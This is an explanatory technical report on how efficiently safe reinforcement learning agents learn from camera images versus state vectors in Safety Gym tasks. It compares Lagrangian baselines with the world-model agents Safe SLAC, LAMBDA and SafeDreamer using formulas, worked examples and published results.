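# Sample efficiency of safe reinforcement learning from images and from state observations

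## Safe reinforcement learning, its two kinds of observation, and how experience is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harm. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost under a set limit. Most of the research is done in simulation and is intended for robots and vehicles. The agent receives either a short vector of sensor or simulator readings (a state observation) or frames from a camera (an image observation).

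Whether the agent observes images or states affects how much experience it needs. Learning from pixels usually takes many interactions with the environment. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* that each interaction can cause harm until the agent has learned to behave safely. In the benchmark paper *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) conclude that learning safe behaviour from pixels is still largely unsolved, though they tested only model-free methods, which learn from experience without learning to predict the environment.

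### One task in two versions

Most work on this question uses Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced at OpenAI in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of its simplest tasks with a cost is PointGoal1. A small robot called Point moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, marked by a green circle. When it gets there, a new goal appears elsewhere and the rest of the layout stays the same.

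Eight hazards lie between the robot and the goal, according to *Goal*, a documentation page of the successor benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. Each hazard is a circle painted on the floor. The robot can drive through hazards, and the straight line to the goal often crosses one, but every step spent inside adds a cost of 1. This level also has a vase, which the robot can knock over without adding any cost. The reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before it starts, so memorising a route doesn't help.

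In the state version, the agent receives a flat vector of 60 numbers per step. Twelve describe the robot's own motion and come from sensors that Safety-Gymnasium lists as an accelerometer, a velocimeter, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, with three readings each. The other 48 are lidar readings of the surroundings, in three rings of 16, one ring each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. The total depends on the settings. In the original Safety Gym code, the file that builds the observation, *engine.py*, defaults to 10 readings per ring.

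Safety Gym's default lidar, called pseudo-lidar, calculates its readings from the true positions of objects in the simulator, whereas real lidar sends out light and measures how far it travels before it hits something. Pseudo-lidar divides the circle around the robot into equal sectors and records how near the closest object of one class is in each sector (0 means there is none). Objects can't hide one another from pseudo-lidar, as they can from a camera.

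Even so, a "state observation" vector is a very good but incomplete summary of the state. Two hazards in the same direction produce a single reading, for the nearer one, and in Safety-Gymnasium's settings the readings reach only 3 units of distance.

In the image version, the agent gets a camera frame instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) used colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels, from the robot's point of view, for its agent LAMBDA. Each frame holds 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, about 205 times as many as the vector. A single frame still lacks some information that the vector includes, such as readings for hazards behind the robot and the robot's current velocity.

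### The problem in symbols

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a model in which the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on those two. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The constrained version adds a cost function and a threshold, and Ray and colleagues proposed it as the standard formalism for the field. In general there can be several costs, each with its own limit. Their benchmark folds them all into one:

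$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the cost budget. The expectation is over the episodes the policy produces. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$, so the robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in a hazard. Tomilin and colleagues still used 25 in 2026.

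The constraint applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with three zero-cost episodes and a fourth with a cost of 100 averages 25 and exactly meets the limit. Stricter versions may, for example, cap the probability of a bad episode or set a limit in every state, but in their image-based work, As and colleagues and Hogewind and colleagues constrain the average.

Ray and colleagues argue for a constraint rather than a penalty subtracted from the reward, because nobody can tell in advance which penalty will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They acknowledge that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that an agent can satisfy a constraint on a badly written cost and still be unsafe. They respond that techniques for learning a reward from human data can also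 learn a cost. Writing the cost function is hardly an issue in PointGoal1, because the simulator detects when the robot is inside a circle.

With a camera, the agent no longer receives $s_t$. It receives an observation $x_t$ that depends on the state but does not determine it. This is a constrained partially observable Markov decision process. The objective and the budget stay the same, but the best policy now has to be a function of everything the agent has observed and done so far, which Hogewind and colleagues write as

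$$\pi(a_t \mid x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})$$

Suppose the robot passes a hazard on its left and keeps driving until the hazard leaves the frame. Turning left is still a bad idea, but the current frame may be identical to one from an empty floor. Only the earlier frames distinguish the two situations. Sometimes the robot should gather more information first. As and colleagues observed that LAMBDA typically rotates until the goal comes into view.

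Practical methods compress the history before giving it to a policy, because by the end of an episode the full history would contain over 12 million numbers. One way to do this is with a latent world model, which learns a compact internal state by predicting what will happen next. The baseline agents of Ray and colleagues had no world model, and their policies were feedforward networks with no memory. This is reasonable when the current vector already contains nearly everything that matters.

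### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget

Most methods in this literature turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Write $J_r$ for the policy's expected episode reward and $J_c$ for its expected episode cost. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

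The algorithm alternates between two moves. It improves the policy on the combined score with $\lambda$ held fixed, and then it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. Over budget, $\lambda$ rises; under budget, it falls, though never below zero. Here are three invented episodes with $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a multiplier that starts at zero:

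| Episode | Cost | Cost minus budget | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Two ways of driving illustrate the effect of the weight $\lambda$ when the cost limit is 25. Reckless driving earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 65, and careful driving earns 14 at a cost of 15. When $\lambda$ is 0, the scores are 20 and 14, so training favours reckless driving. At $\lambda = 0.60$, the reckless score is $20 - 0.6 \times 40 = -4$ and the careful score is $14 + 0.6 \times 10 = 20$. Careful driving scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.12. The method is attractive because designers don't have to guess that number beforehand.

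Real implementations estimate $J_c$ from many episodes. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes, between updates for the simpler robots. The table also shows that the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget. A Lagrangian method therefore steers the policy back towards the budget but cannot prevent the first collisions.

Three model-free methods serve as the standard baselines:

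- PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small.
- TRPO-Lagrangian adds it to Trust Region Policy Optimization, an older relative that puts an explicit limit on how far one update may move the policy.
- Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps no running multiplier and instead computes a fresh penalty at every update, by solving an approximate version of the constrained problem.

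### Six tasks and three scores

Safety Gym has eighteen tasks with costs. Running all of them several times takes a lot of compute, so Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six, called SG6, which includes at least one example of every robot, every type of task and both constrained difficulty levels. Much of the evidence about learning from images comes from these six tasks.

| Task | What the robot has to do | What adds cost |
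|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Hazards |
| PointGoal2 | The same, on a more crowded floor | Hazards and vases |
| PointButton1 | Press whichever button is highlighted | Hazards, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins |
| PointPush1 | Push a box into the goal area | Hazards |
| CarGoal1 | PointGoal1 with a car that steers by driving two wheels separately | Hazards |
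| DoggoGoal1 | PointGoal1 with a four-legged robot that has twelve joint controls | Hazards |

Ray and colleagues score a training run on three quantities. The average episode reward $J_r$ and average episode cost $J_c$ describe the policy. The cost rate $\rho_c$, which As and colleagues call cost regret, describes the training and is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25 per episode, a cost rate of $25/1000 = 0.025$ means that the average cost of a training episode equaled the budget.

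Agents are compared after the same number of training steps. An agent that exceeds the budget at that point ranks below one that meets it, regardless of reward. If both meet the budget, the better agent is the one with a higher reward or a lower cost rate, provided it is no worse on the other measure.

A reward of 15 may be excellent in one task and poor in another, so averages over SG6 need a common scale. The convention is to divide by the results of PPO trained with no constraint at all:

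$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar J_c=\frac{\max(0,\ J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\ J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

A normalised reward of 1 matches an agent that ignores safety. A normalised cost of 0 means that the policy is within budget, and 1 means that it overspends as badly as unconstrained PPO. The SG6 averages that Ray and colleagues report for state observations look like this:

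| Method | Normalised reward | Normalised cost above budget | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.38 | 0.056 | 0.323 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.025 | 0.322 |
| CPO | 1.021 | 0.573 | 0.677 |

CPO gets as much reward as an agent with no constraint, but it removes less than half of the excess cost. The two Lagrangian methods come close to the cost budget but lose about half of the reward or more. Each figure is based on three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings, so small differences deserve little weight, but the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is large enough to trust.

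Normalising by unconstrained PPO's reward can distort image-based results, because a task where PPO earns little can dominate the average. LAMBDA's average normalised reward on SG6 is 1.526, which is above PPO's reference value of 1 only because of DoggoGoal1. LAMBDA scores 5.400 on that task and averages about 0.75 on the other five. Its raw reward on DoggoGoal1 is 5.867, which implies a PPO reference of only about 1.1, whereas Ray and colleagues found that unconstrained agents earned high rewards with the same robot after 100 million steps. As and colleagues recorded their DoggoGoal1 results at 2 million steps, so their PPO reference probably comes from an agent that had barely learned to walk. Using that reference is a fair way to measure progress at 2 million steps, but an average over six tasks should not depend so heavily on it.

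### What counts as experience, and what counts as efficient

This report measures experience in environment steps, which are easy to confuse with physics steps and decisions. By default, Safety Gym's engine runs ten physics steps in each environment step. A decision can cover more than one environment step. LAMBDA, for example, uses an action repeat of 2, so it holds each chosen action for two environment steps and makes 500 decisions in a 1,000-step episode. A paper that counted decisions would report half as much experience for the same LAMBDA training run.

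Steps simulated by a learned model do not count as experience. As and colleagues report 12 million simulated interactions for every real episode. These steps take computing time, but they cannot cause a real collision. Test episodes do not count either, at least for LAMBDA, because the data from them is discarded.

Even once the unit of experience is fixed, "sample efficient" can mean two things. It usually means that an agent needs few environment steps to reach a good reward within the cost budget. It can also mean that the agent does little damage while learning. OpenAI's post announcing the *Safety Gym* suite (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Benchmark papers have often neglected this second sense. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many of them compare algorithms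 only by the reward and cost of the final policy.

On PointGoal1, LAMBDA's policy was within the cost budget of 25 per episode after a million training steps, but the average episode during training was over it. The final policy earned a reward of 18.8 at a cost of 11.2 per episode. The cost rate over training was 0.034 per step, or 34 per 1,000-step episode.

The cost rate is also an imperfect measure of harm. Ray and colleagues chose it over total cost partly because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that a much longer run can hide a high cost rate early in training by averaging it with lower rates later. This is a serious problem for comparisons between image and state observations, because the runs often differ in length by a factor of ten. For example, an agent that trains for 1 million steps at a cost rate of 0.034 accumulates 34,000 units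 of cost, while one that trains for 10 million steps at 0.025 accumulates 250,000, even though it has the better rate and stays on budget. Total cost is the better measure if each unit is a collision with something that breaks, and the cost rate is better if the question is how carefully the agent behaves per hour of practice.

Ray and colleagues suspected that the standard baselines could make only limited progress on this second sense of efficiency. A model-free method that doesn't store past experience must keep having unsafe encounters to keep learning from them. They therefore considered methods with a memory, and methods that learn a model of the environment, particularly interesting.

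## The view that images require a latent world model

Ray and colleagues suspected that memory and learned models would help, and this idea has mainly been tested in agents that learn from cameras. Safe SLAC (2022), LAMBDA (2022) and SafeDreamer (2023) all learn a latent world model, which predicts how its compact internal state (the latent state), the reward and the cost will change. The strong form of the view is that an agent needs such a model to learn safe behaviour from images in a tolerable number of environment steps. The three agents' designers mostly claim only that a model makes learning from images much more efficient.

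### The argument for a model

A single camera frame does not show the robot's velocity or anything behind the robot. A robot parked just in front of a hazard and one driving towards it at full speed can produce the same picture, although only the moving one needs to brake. Hogewind and colleagues therefore argue that a good policy has to estimate the true state from the sequence of observations.

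Learning to predict the next frame is one way to get such an estimate. The robot's speed determines how far the scene will shift between frames, so a model can predict the shift correctly only if its latent state contains the speed. The latent state must also retain information about a hazard that has left the frame, or the model cannot predict what will reappear when the robot turns back.

Sparse training signals are another difficulty. A vision network starts out unable to tell a hazard from the floor and improves only through corrections to its outputs. An agent that learns from reward and cost alone gets just two numbers per step, and the cost is nearly always zero. Even a policy that spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards incurs a cost on only 2.5% of them. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that sparse and unevenly distributed costs are hard to predict directly.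 This slows the training of a safety critic, a network that estimates a policy's future cost.

An agent that also predicts the next frame can check its predictions against another 12,288 pixel values at every step, whether or not it incurs a cost. That count exaggerates the benefit, because neighbouring pixels are similar and many show only floor. The argument is also more convincing for cost than for reward, since the reward in PointGoal1 already changes at every step as the robot moves.

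Another argument for a world model is that it could reduce the harm done during training. As and colleagues designed LAMBDA to encounter unsafe events in imagined rollouts instead of real trajectories. An imagined rollout is a sequence of future latent states that the model generates without any action in the environment. They add that if a person has to supervise training, fewer real steps also mean less supervision. The model still has to learn from real data which situations lead to a cost, so unless somebody supplies a dataset, the agent's first collisions have to be real.

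These considerations favor different designs. Hidden information favors giving the agent a memory, which a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) can provide without predicting anything. Weak training signals favor adding a prediction task, and the danger of practicing in the real environment favors generating experience inside the model. Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer rely on their models to different degrees, so comparing them gives some idea of which consideration matters most.

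### How the model learns

The three models differ in architecture, but all of them process a new frame in roughly this way:

1. Before the frame arrives, a transition network takes the current latent state $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ and outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state, $p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$.
2. When frame $x_{t+1}$ arrives, an encoder (a convolutional network, the standard type for images) compresses it into a short list of features.
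3. An inference network combines these features with $z_t$ and $a_t$ and outputs a corrected distribution, $q(z_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},z_t,a_t)$. A sample from this distribution becomes the new latent state.
4. From the new latent state, other networks predict the frame itself, the reward and the cost.

Training adjusts all of these networks together to minimise a single loss. In the notation of Hogewind and colleagues it is

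$$J_M=\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t\Big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\log p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})+D_{KL}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},z_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the decoded frame differs from the real one. For the Gaussian distribution that Safe SLAC uses, it amounts to the squared error over all the pixels, divided by twice a variance that the designer chooses. A larger variance makes pixel errors count for less relative to the other terms. Hogewind and colleagues got better results with a large variance, 0.4, whereas the designers of the method they extended had found low variances best in most environments. Successive frames in Safety Gym differ a lot, which may be the reason.

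The reward term has the same form but covers a single number. For the cost, which is 0 or 1, Safe SLAC's model outputs a probability. When the robot is inside a hazard, the term is $-\ln 0.02\approx 3.9$ if the model gave this a probability of 2%, and about 0.1 if it gave 90%.

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the distribution over the latent state before the frame arrives with the distribution after the frame is used to correct it. For example, one component of the latent state might encode the distance to a hazard. If the transition network predicts 2 metres and the frame implies 1 metre, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the divergence is $(2-1)^2/(2\times 0.5^2)=2$. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

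Minimising this divergence term trains the transition network to predict well and discourages the encoder from storing details that can't be predicted. Both effects matter in imagined rollouts, where no frames correct bad predictions. In SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues split the divergence into two parts, with a weight of 0.5 on moving the prediction towards the state inferred from the frame and 0.1 on moving that state towards the prediction, so the term adjusts the transition network more than the encoder.

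Safe SLAC extends a method that had no cost term. Hogewind and colleagues added one so that the latent state would include information about safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. In PointGoal1, for example, the reward does not depend on hazards, so a latent state with no information about them could predict the reward perfectly.

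The reconstruction term trains the model to represent hazards, but perhaps too weakly. If a distant hazard covers 40 of the frame's 4,096 pixels, leaving it out makes only about 1% of the reconstructed image wrong. The cost term penalises the omission directly.

A weakness of learning costs in a world model is that unsafe steps are rare, and they become rarer as the agent improves. In LAMBDA, As and colleagues therefore gave these steps more weight in the cost loss. Huang and colleagues varied this weight in SafeDreamer, training for 1 million steps on PointGoal1 and 2 million on PointGoal2, and found that a higher weight could help reduce the cost. They recommend tuning it separately for each environment.

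### Safe SLAC: the model as a state estimator

Hogewind and colleagues built Safe SLAC on an earlier agent, Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic (SLAC). The actor is the policy, and a critic is a network that estimates how much reward or cost will follow from an action. Safe SLAC uses its world model only to infer the latent state, which has 232 numbers, about a fiftieth as many as a camera frame.

The algorithm first takes random actions for 60,000 environment steps and stores the experience in a replay buffer. It then trains the model on this data for 30,000 updates before it starts training the policy. After that, it alternates between collecting new experience and updating all the networks on short sequences from the buffer.

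The safety critic $Q^c$ learns to satisfy

$$Q^c(z_t,a_t)\approx c_t+\gamma_c\,Q^c(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $\gamma_c=0.995$ gives slightly less weight to later costs. In words, the predicted cost from now on should equal the cost at this step plus the predicted cost from the next step on. Every $c_t$ in this calculation is a cost that the agent really incurred, because Safe SLAC generates no imagined rollouts. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high value of

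$$Q^r(z_t,a_t)-\lambda\,Q^c(z_t,a_t)$$

plus a bonus for keeping some randomness in its behaviour. Here $Q^r$ is the matching critic for reward and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier.

Earlier work adjusted $\lambda$ using the safety critic's predictions. Hogewind and colleagues found that the critic was so biased that the agent couldn't learn safe policies, and known remedies didn't fix this. They instead adjusted $\lambda$ using the real cost of each training episode. The critic's output was accurate enough to indicate which actions were more dangerous, but not whether the policy was within budget.

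Safe SLAC did about as well as LAMBDA on the SG6 tasks. Hogewind and colleagues ran three random seeds per task and compared their results with the LAMBDA scores published by As and colleagues. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it needed roughly 40% more steps to match LAMBDA, but it continued to improve afterwards. It slightly exceeded the cost limit on DoggoGoal1 until the researchers tripled the learning rate of the Lagrange multiplier. Neither agent learned to push the box in PointPush1.

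This is evidence against the view that imagined practice is essential, because an agent that never practised in its model performed about as well as one that did so on a very large scale. The simpler design also ran faster, taking 10 hours and 14 minutes for a million steps on PointGoal1, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

Hogewind and colleagues also tested whether the policy needs the latent state as its input. On PointGoal2, they gave one version the latent state and another a short history of observations and actions. Both became safe, and the version with the latent state earned more reward. This result only modestly supports using a latent state, because both versions still had a world model, which supplied the input to their critics.

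A replay buffer could also explain part of Safe SLAC's efficiency. It lets the agent learn from the same real step many times, whereas PPO-Lagrangian and the other standard baselines use recent data and then discard it. Comparing Safe SLAC with those baselines therefore can't separate the benefit of the model from that of reusing data.

### LAMBDA: practice in imagined rollouts

LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent) infers a latent state in much the same way, but its policy and critics learn from imagined rollouts. For each update, it takes 32 stored sequences of 50 steps and infers a latent state for every step. From each of these 1,600 states, it generates a 15-step rollout with each of five versions of the model, using the current policy to choose the actions. That makes 1,600 × 15 × 5 = 120,000 imagined steps per update. With 100 updates per real episode, the total is the 12 million that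 As and colleagues report, or 24,000 imagined decisions for each real one.

The world model is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted reward and cost many steps later, and adjust the policy accordingly. A rollout covers 15 decisions, or 30 environment steps with LAMBDA's action repeat of 2. The critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the rollout.

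Training a policy in a learned model pushes it towards whatever scores well there, including behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. If the model mistakenly predicts that a gap between two hazards is wide enough, the policy will learn to drive through it. As and colleagues responded by making LAMBDA keep a probability distribution over the model's weights instead of a single best set. They built this distribution from the weights that the model passes through during training, which takes less memory and computing time than training several models separately. The five versions are samples from this distribution, and they should agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce.

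LAMBDA then takes the best reward estimate and the worst cost estimate among the five. As and colleagues write the idea as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P}\ J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}\ J_c(\pi,p)\le d$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of models that are plausible given the data. With a budget of 25, an invented policy might get these estimates:

| Sampled model | Estimated reward | Estimated cost |
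|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 |
| 5 | 15 | 19 |
| Average of the five | 15.8 | 22 |
| Estimate that LAMBDA uses | 19 | 31 |

An agent that used the averages would treat this policy as 3 units under budget. LAMBDA treats it as 6 units over, so the multiplier rises and the policy becomes more cautious. The high reward estimate counteracts this caution by encouraging the agent to try behaviour that might turn out well. The two estimates can come from different models. Here the reward comes from model 4 and the cost from model 2, so the combination may not be likely under any single model.

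As and colleagues compared this scheme with a version of LAMBDA that averaged over the five models. The averaging version generally received less reward, learned more slowly and was less safe, and it failed to solve PointButton1. A later paper, *ActSafe* (2024), isolates the effect of pessimism in a simpler setting, a simulated pendulum whose state the agent observes directly. The agent incurred safety costs while learning only when it did not use pessimistic estimates.

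A theoretical weakness of this approach is that As and colleagues assume the true environment is among the plausible models. If all five samples have the same blind spot, for example because the robot has never approached a hazard from a particular angle, the worst of the five estimates may still be too low.

Pessimism can also reduce reward. LAMBDA finished PointGoal2 with an average cost of 9.1, against a limit of 25. Hogewind and colleagues think this unused cost budget explains why Safe SLAC eventually earned more reward on that task.

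As and colleagues also replaced LAMBDA's trained policy with a planner that used the same world model to search for a good sequence of actions before every move. The planner did considerably worse, even with a good model, because it had no critics and so did not account for anything beyond its short horizon. It failed to find the goal when the goal was out of view.

### SafeDreamer: planning under a cost budget

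In SafeDreamer (ICLR 2024), Huang and colleagues returned to planning, this time with critics. It builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns a latent world model and trains its policy on imagined rollouts but does not account for cost. Some versions of SafeDreamer plan online, before each action, while another uses the model only to train an actor in the background.

One round of the online planner goes as follows:

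1. The planner starts with a bell-shaped distribution for each of the next 15 actions and draws 500 action sequences from these distributions. An actor trained purely for reward can propose extra sequences, though the settings for images appear to include none.
2. The world model rolls each sequence forward from the current latent state and predicts the reward and cost at every step. The critics estimate what would come after the last step.
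3. The planner adds up the predicted costs of each sequence and scales the sum to a full episode. A sequence counts as safe if the result is below the budget.
4. If enough sequences are safe, the planner discards the others and ranks the safe ones by predicted reward. If too few are safe, it ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. It takes the top-ranked sequences and calculates the mean and spread of each action. These define the distributions for the next round.

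After six rounds, the planner draws a sequence from the final distributions. The agent takes only the first action, and the planner starts again at the next decision.

Step 3 uses the formula

$$J_c'=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat c_t$$

in which $H$ is the planning horizon of 15, $L$ is the length of an episode and $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost (leaving out a small discount for later steps). Here is a scaled-down round with five invented sequences, $L=1{,}000$ and SafeDreamer's budget of 2 for image tasks. At least two sequences have to be safe, and the planner keeps the best two.

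| Sequence | Predicted cost over 15 steps | Scaled to an episode | Predicted reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Safe, ranked second |
| B | 0.024 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Safe, ranked first |
| C | 0.900 | 60 | 2.8 | Discarded |
| D | 0.018 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Safe, ranked third |
| E | 0.300 | 20 | 2.3 | Discarded |

The next round would search around A and B, although C and E have higher predicted reward. If B and D had also been unsafe, leaving only A within the budget, the planner would have ignored reward for this round and moved towards the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

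The filter is strict because a single step in a hazard scales up to about 67 per episode, far above the budget of 2, so the planner allows almost no predicted contact. The filter also depends on very accurate cost predictions. If a cost model output 0.003 for every step on an empty floor, each sequence would have a scaled cost of 3, and none would count as safe. Huang and colleagues set the budget at 2 rather than zero because small errors in the cost model would otherwise make the planner too conservative to learn.

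A hazard can also lie just beyond the 15-step horizon. One planning version, OSRP-Lag, deals with this by ranking the safe sequences on predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times a long-term cost estimate, which includes the safety critic's prediction. It adjusts $\lambda$ based on the real cost of recent episodes, including whether that cost is rising.

Planning this way takes 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 predicted steps for one action. Huang and colleagues offer the background version, BSRP-Lag, for situations that require quick reactions. Its actor trains on 15-step imagined rollouts and learns to maximise reward under a penalty for predicted cost, much like LAMBDA's policy. When the agent acts, the model only infers the latent state, and the actor chooses the action directly.

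Wang and colleagues distinguish these two uses as planning with a model and learning from imagination. They point out that a policy trained in imagination can retain the model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

| Agent | What the model does | Data for the safety critic | How the agent chooses an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC | Infers the latent state | Recorded real steps | Trained policy |
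| LAMBDA | Also generates rollouts for training, from five sampled models | Imagined steps | Trained policy |
| SafeDreamer, background version | Also generates rollouts for training, from one model | Imagined steps | Trained policy |
| SafeDreamer, planning versions | Also simulates candidate actions before every move | Imagined steps | Search over action sequences |

The better way to use SafeDreamer's model depended on the task. On PointButton1, where some obstacles move, OSRP (the planning version without a multiplier) earned more reward than the background version. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning let the agent respond to the movements as they happened. The background version did better on PointPush1, where it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a trick the planners had trouble finding in a 15-step search.

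### SafeDreamer's results from images

The main experiment used five tasks with camera images: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, with five runs per experiment. SafeDreamer's background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, SafeDreamer is the first algorithm to reach a nearly zero final cost in Safety-Gymnasium from vision alone.

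The reduction in cost is impressive, but it is little evidence for or against planning, because the version that achieved it doesn't plan online. That version also differs from LAMBDA in several other ways, including its world model, which comes from DreamerV3. LAMBDA's comes from a much earlier Dreamer, and Huang and colleagues themselves blame that older design for some of LAMBDA's weaknesses. A better general-purpose world model may account for much of the gain.

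The cost limit also affects the comparison. Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 for Safe SLAC and for LAMBDA, which As and colleagues had developed for a limit of 25, so that all the agents had the same target. They kept most of the other settings. The comparison therefore tests which agent can get close to zero cost, and doesn't show that SafeDreamer would be much better under the usual limit. When Huang and colleagues varied SafeDreamer's own limit on PointGoal1, lower limits tended to reduce reward.

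The choice of competitors is the bigger problem for the question of whether images *require* a model. LAMBDA, Safe SLAC and DreamerV3 all learn world models, and another competitor planned with the true simulator. The model-free baselines appear only in the tests with vector observations, so the image experiments compare only agents that have models.

The competitor that took its predictions from the true simulator had no critics, and it struggled to stay safe on tasks with dense or moving obstacles, such as PointButton1. Earlier, As and colleagues had seen a similar failure with a learned model. In both cases, accurate predictions over a short horizon did not make up for the lack of a long-term cost estimate.

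Huang and colleagues also report raw scores for the background version on two image-based driving tasks. In FormulaOne, the agent has a first-person view of a racetrack and must avoid barriers and fences. In Car-Racing, it sees the car from above, and each step on which a wheel skids adds a cost of 1.

| Task | Agent | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne, level 1 | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
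| FormulaOne, level 1 | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |

SafeDreamer earned about 21% less reward than DreamerV3 in FormulaOne and 1.5% less in Car-Racing, and nearly eliminated the cost in both. These results make it less likely that its success depends on something peculiar to the five navigation tasks. However, DreamerV3 does not take cost into account, so it is a weak baseline for safety.

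### What happens when parts of the model are missing

The most direct evidence for the view comes from ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system and retrain it. Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss from SafeDreamer and trained it on PointGoal1. Reward rose more slowly, and cost did not fall. They suggest that a model that reconstructs its observations more precisely also predicts cost more accurately.

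This fits the argument about weak training signals rather well. Without the reconstruction loss, only the reward, cost and KL terms shaped the latent state. Reward was enough for the agent to make some progress towards the goal, but it gives no information about hazards, and the cost signal alone apparently didn't make up for that.

In another ablation, on PointGoal2, Huang and colleagues varied the size of the latent state, and cost fell further with a larger one. A crowded floor has more objects to track, so a latent state that is too small could plausibly lose some of the hazards. Wang and colleagues list this as a general risk of latent models: compression can blur or drop information about hazards, and inspecting the latent state may not reveal the loss.

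Each of these results comes from one agent on one task. A larger latent state also gives the policy and critics a richer input, so some of the benefit might come from capacity that would help any network. SafeDreamer without the reconstruction loss still has a latent world model with a transition network, imagined rollouts and predictions of reward and cost, so the experiment that removes this loss compares a well-trained world model with a poorly trained one. It shows that SafeDreamer needs its reconstruction loss, at least on PointGoal1, but it can't show that every agent that learns from images needs a world model.

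To test that claim, researchers would have to train a model-free agent on the same images for the same number of steps, with a memory of comparable quality and equal reuse of past data. A model-free agent could also get a richer training signal from another auxiliary task. Tomilin and colleagues' poor results with model-free methods on pixels are suggestive but also inconclusive, because the comparison included no world-model agent.

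A world model may not need to reconstruct images. MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing observations. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that useful planning doesn't depend on reconstruction, but they warn that such a model may omit facts that matter for safety but not for the task.

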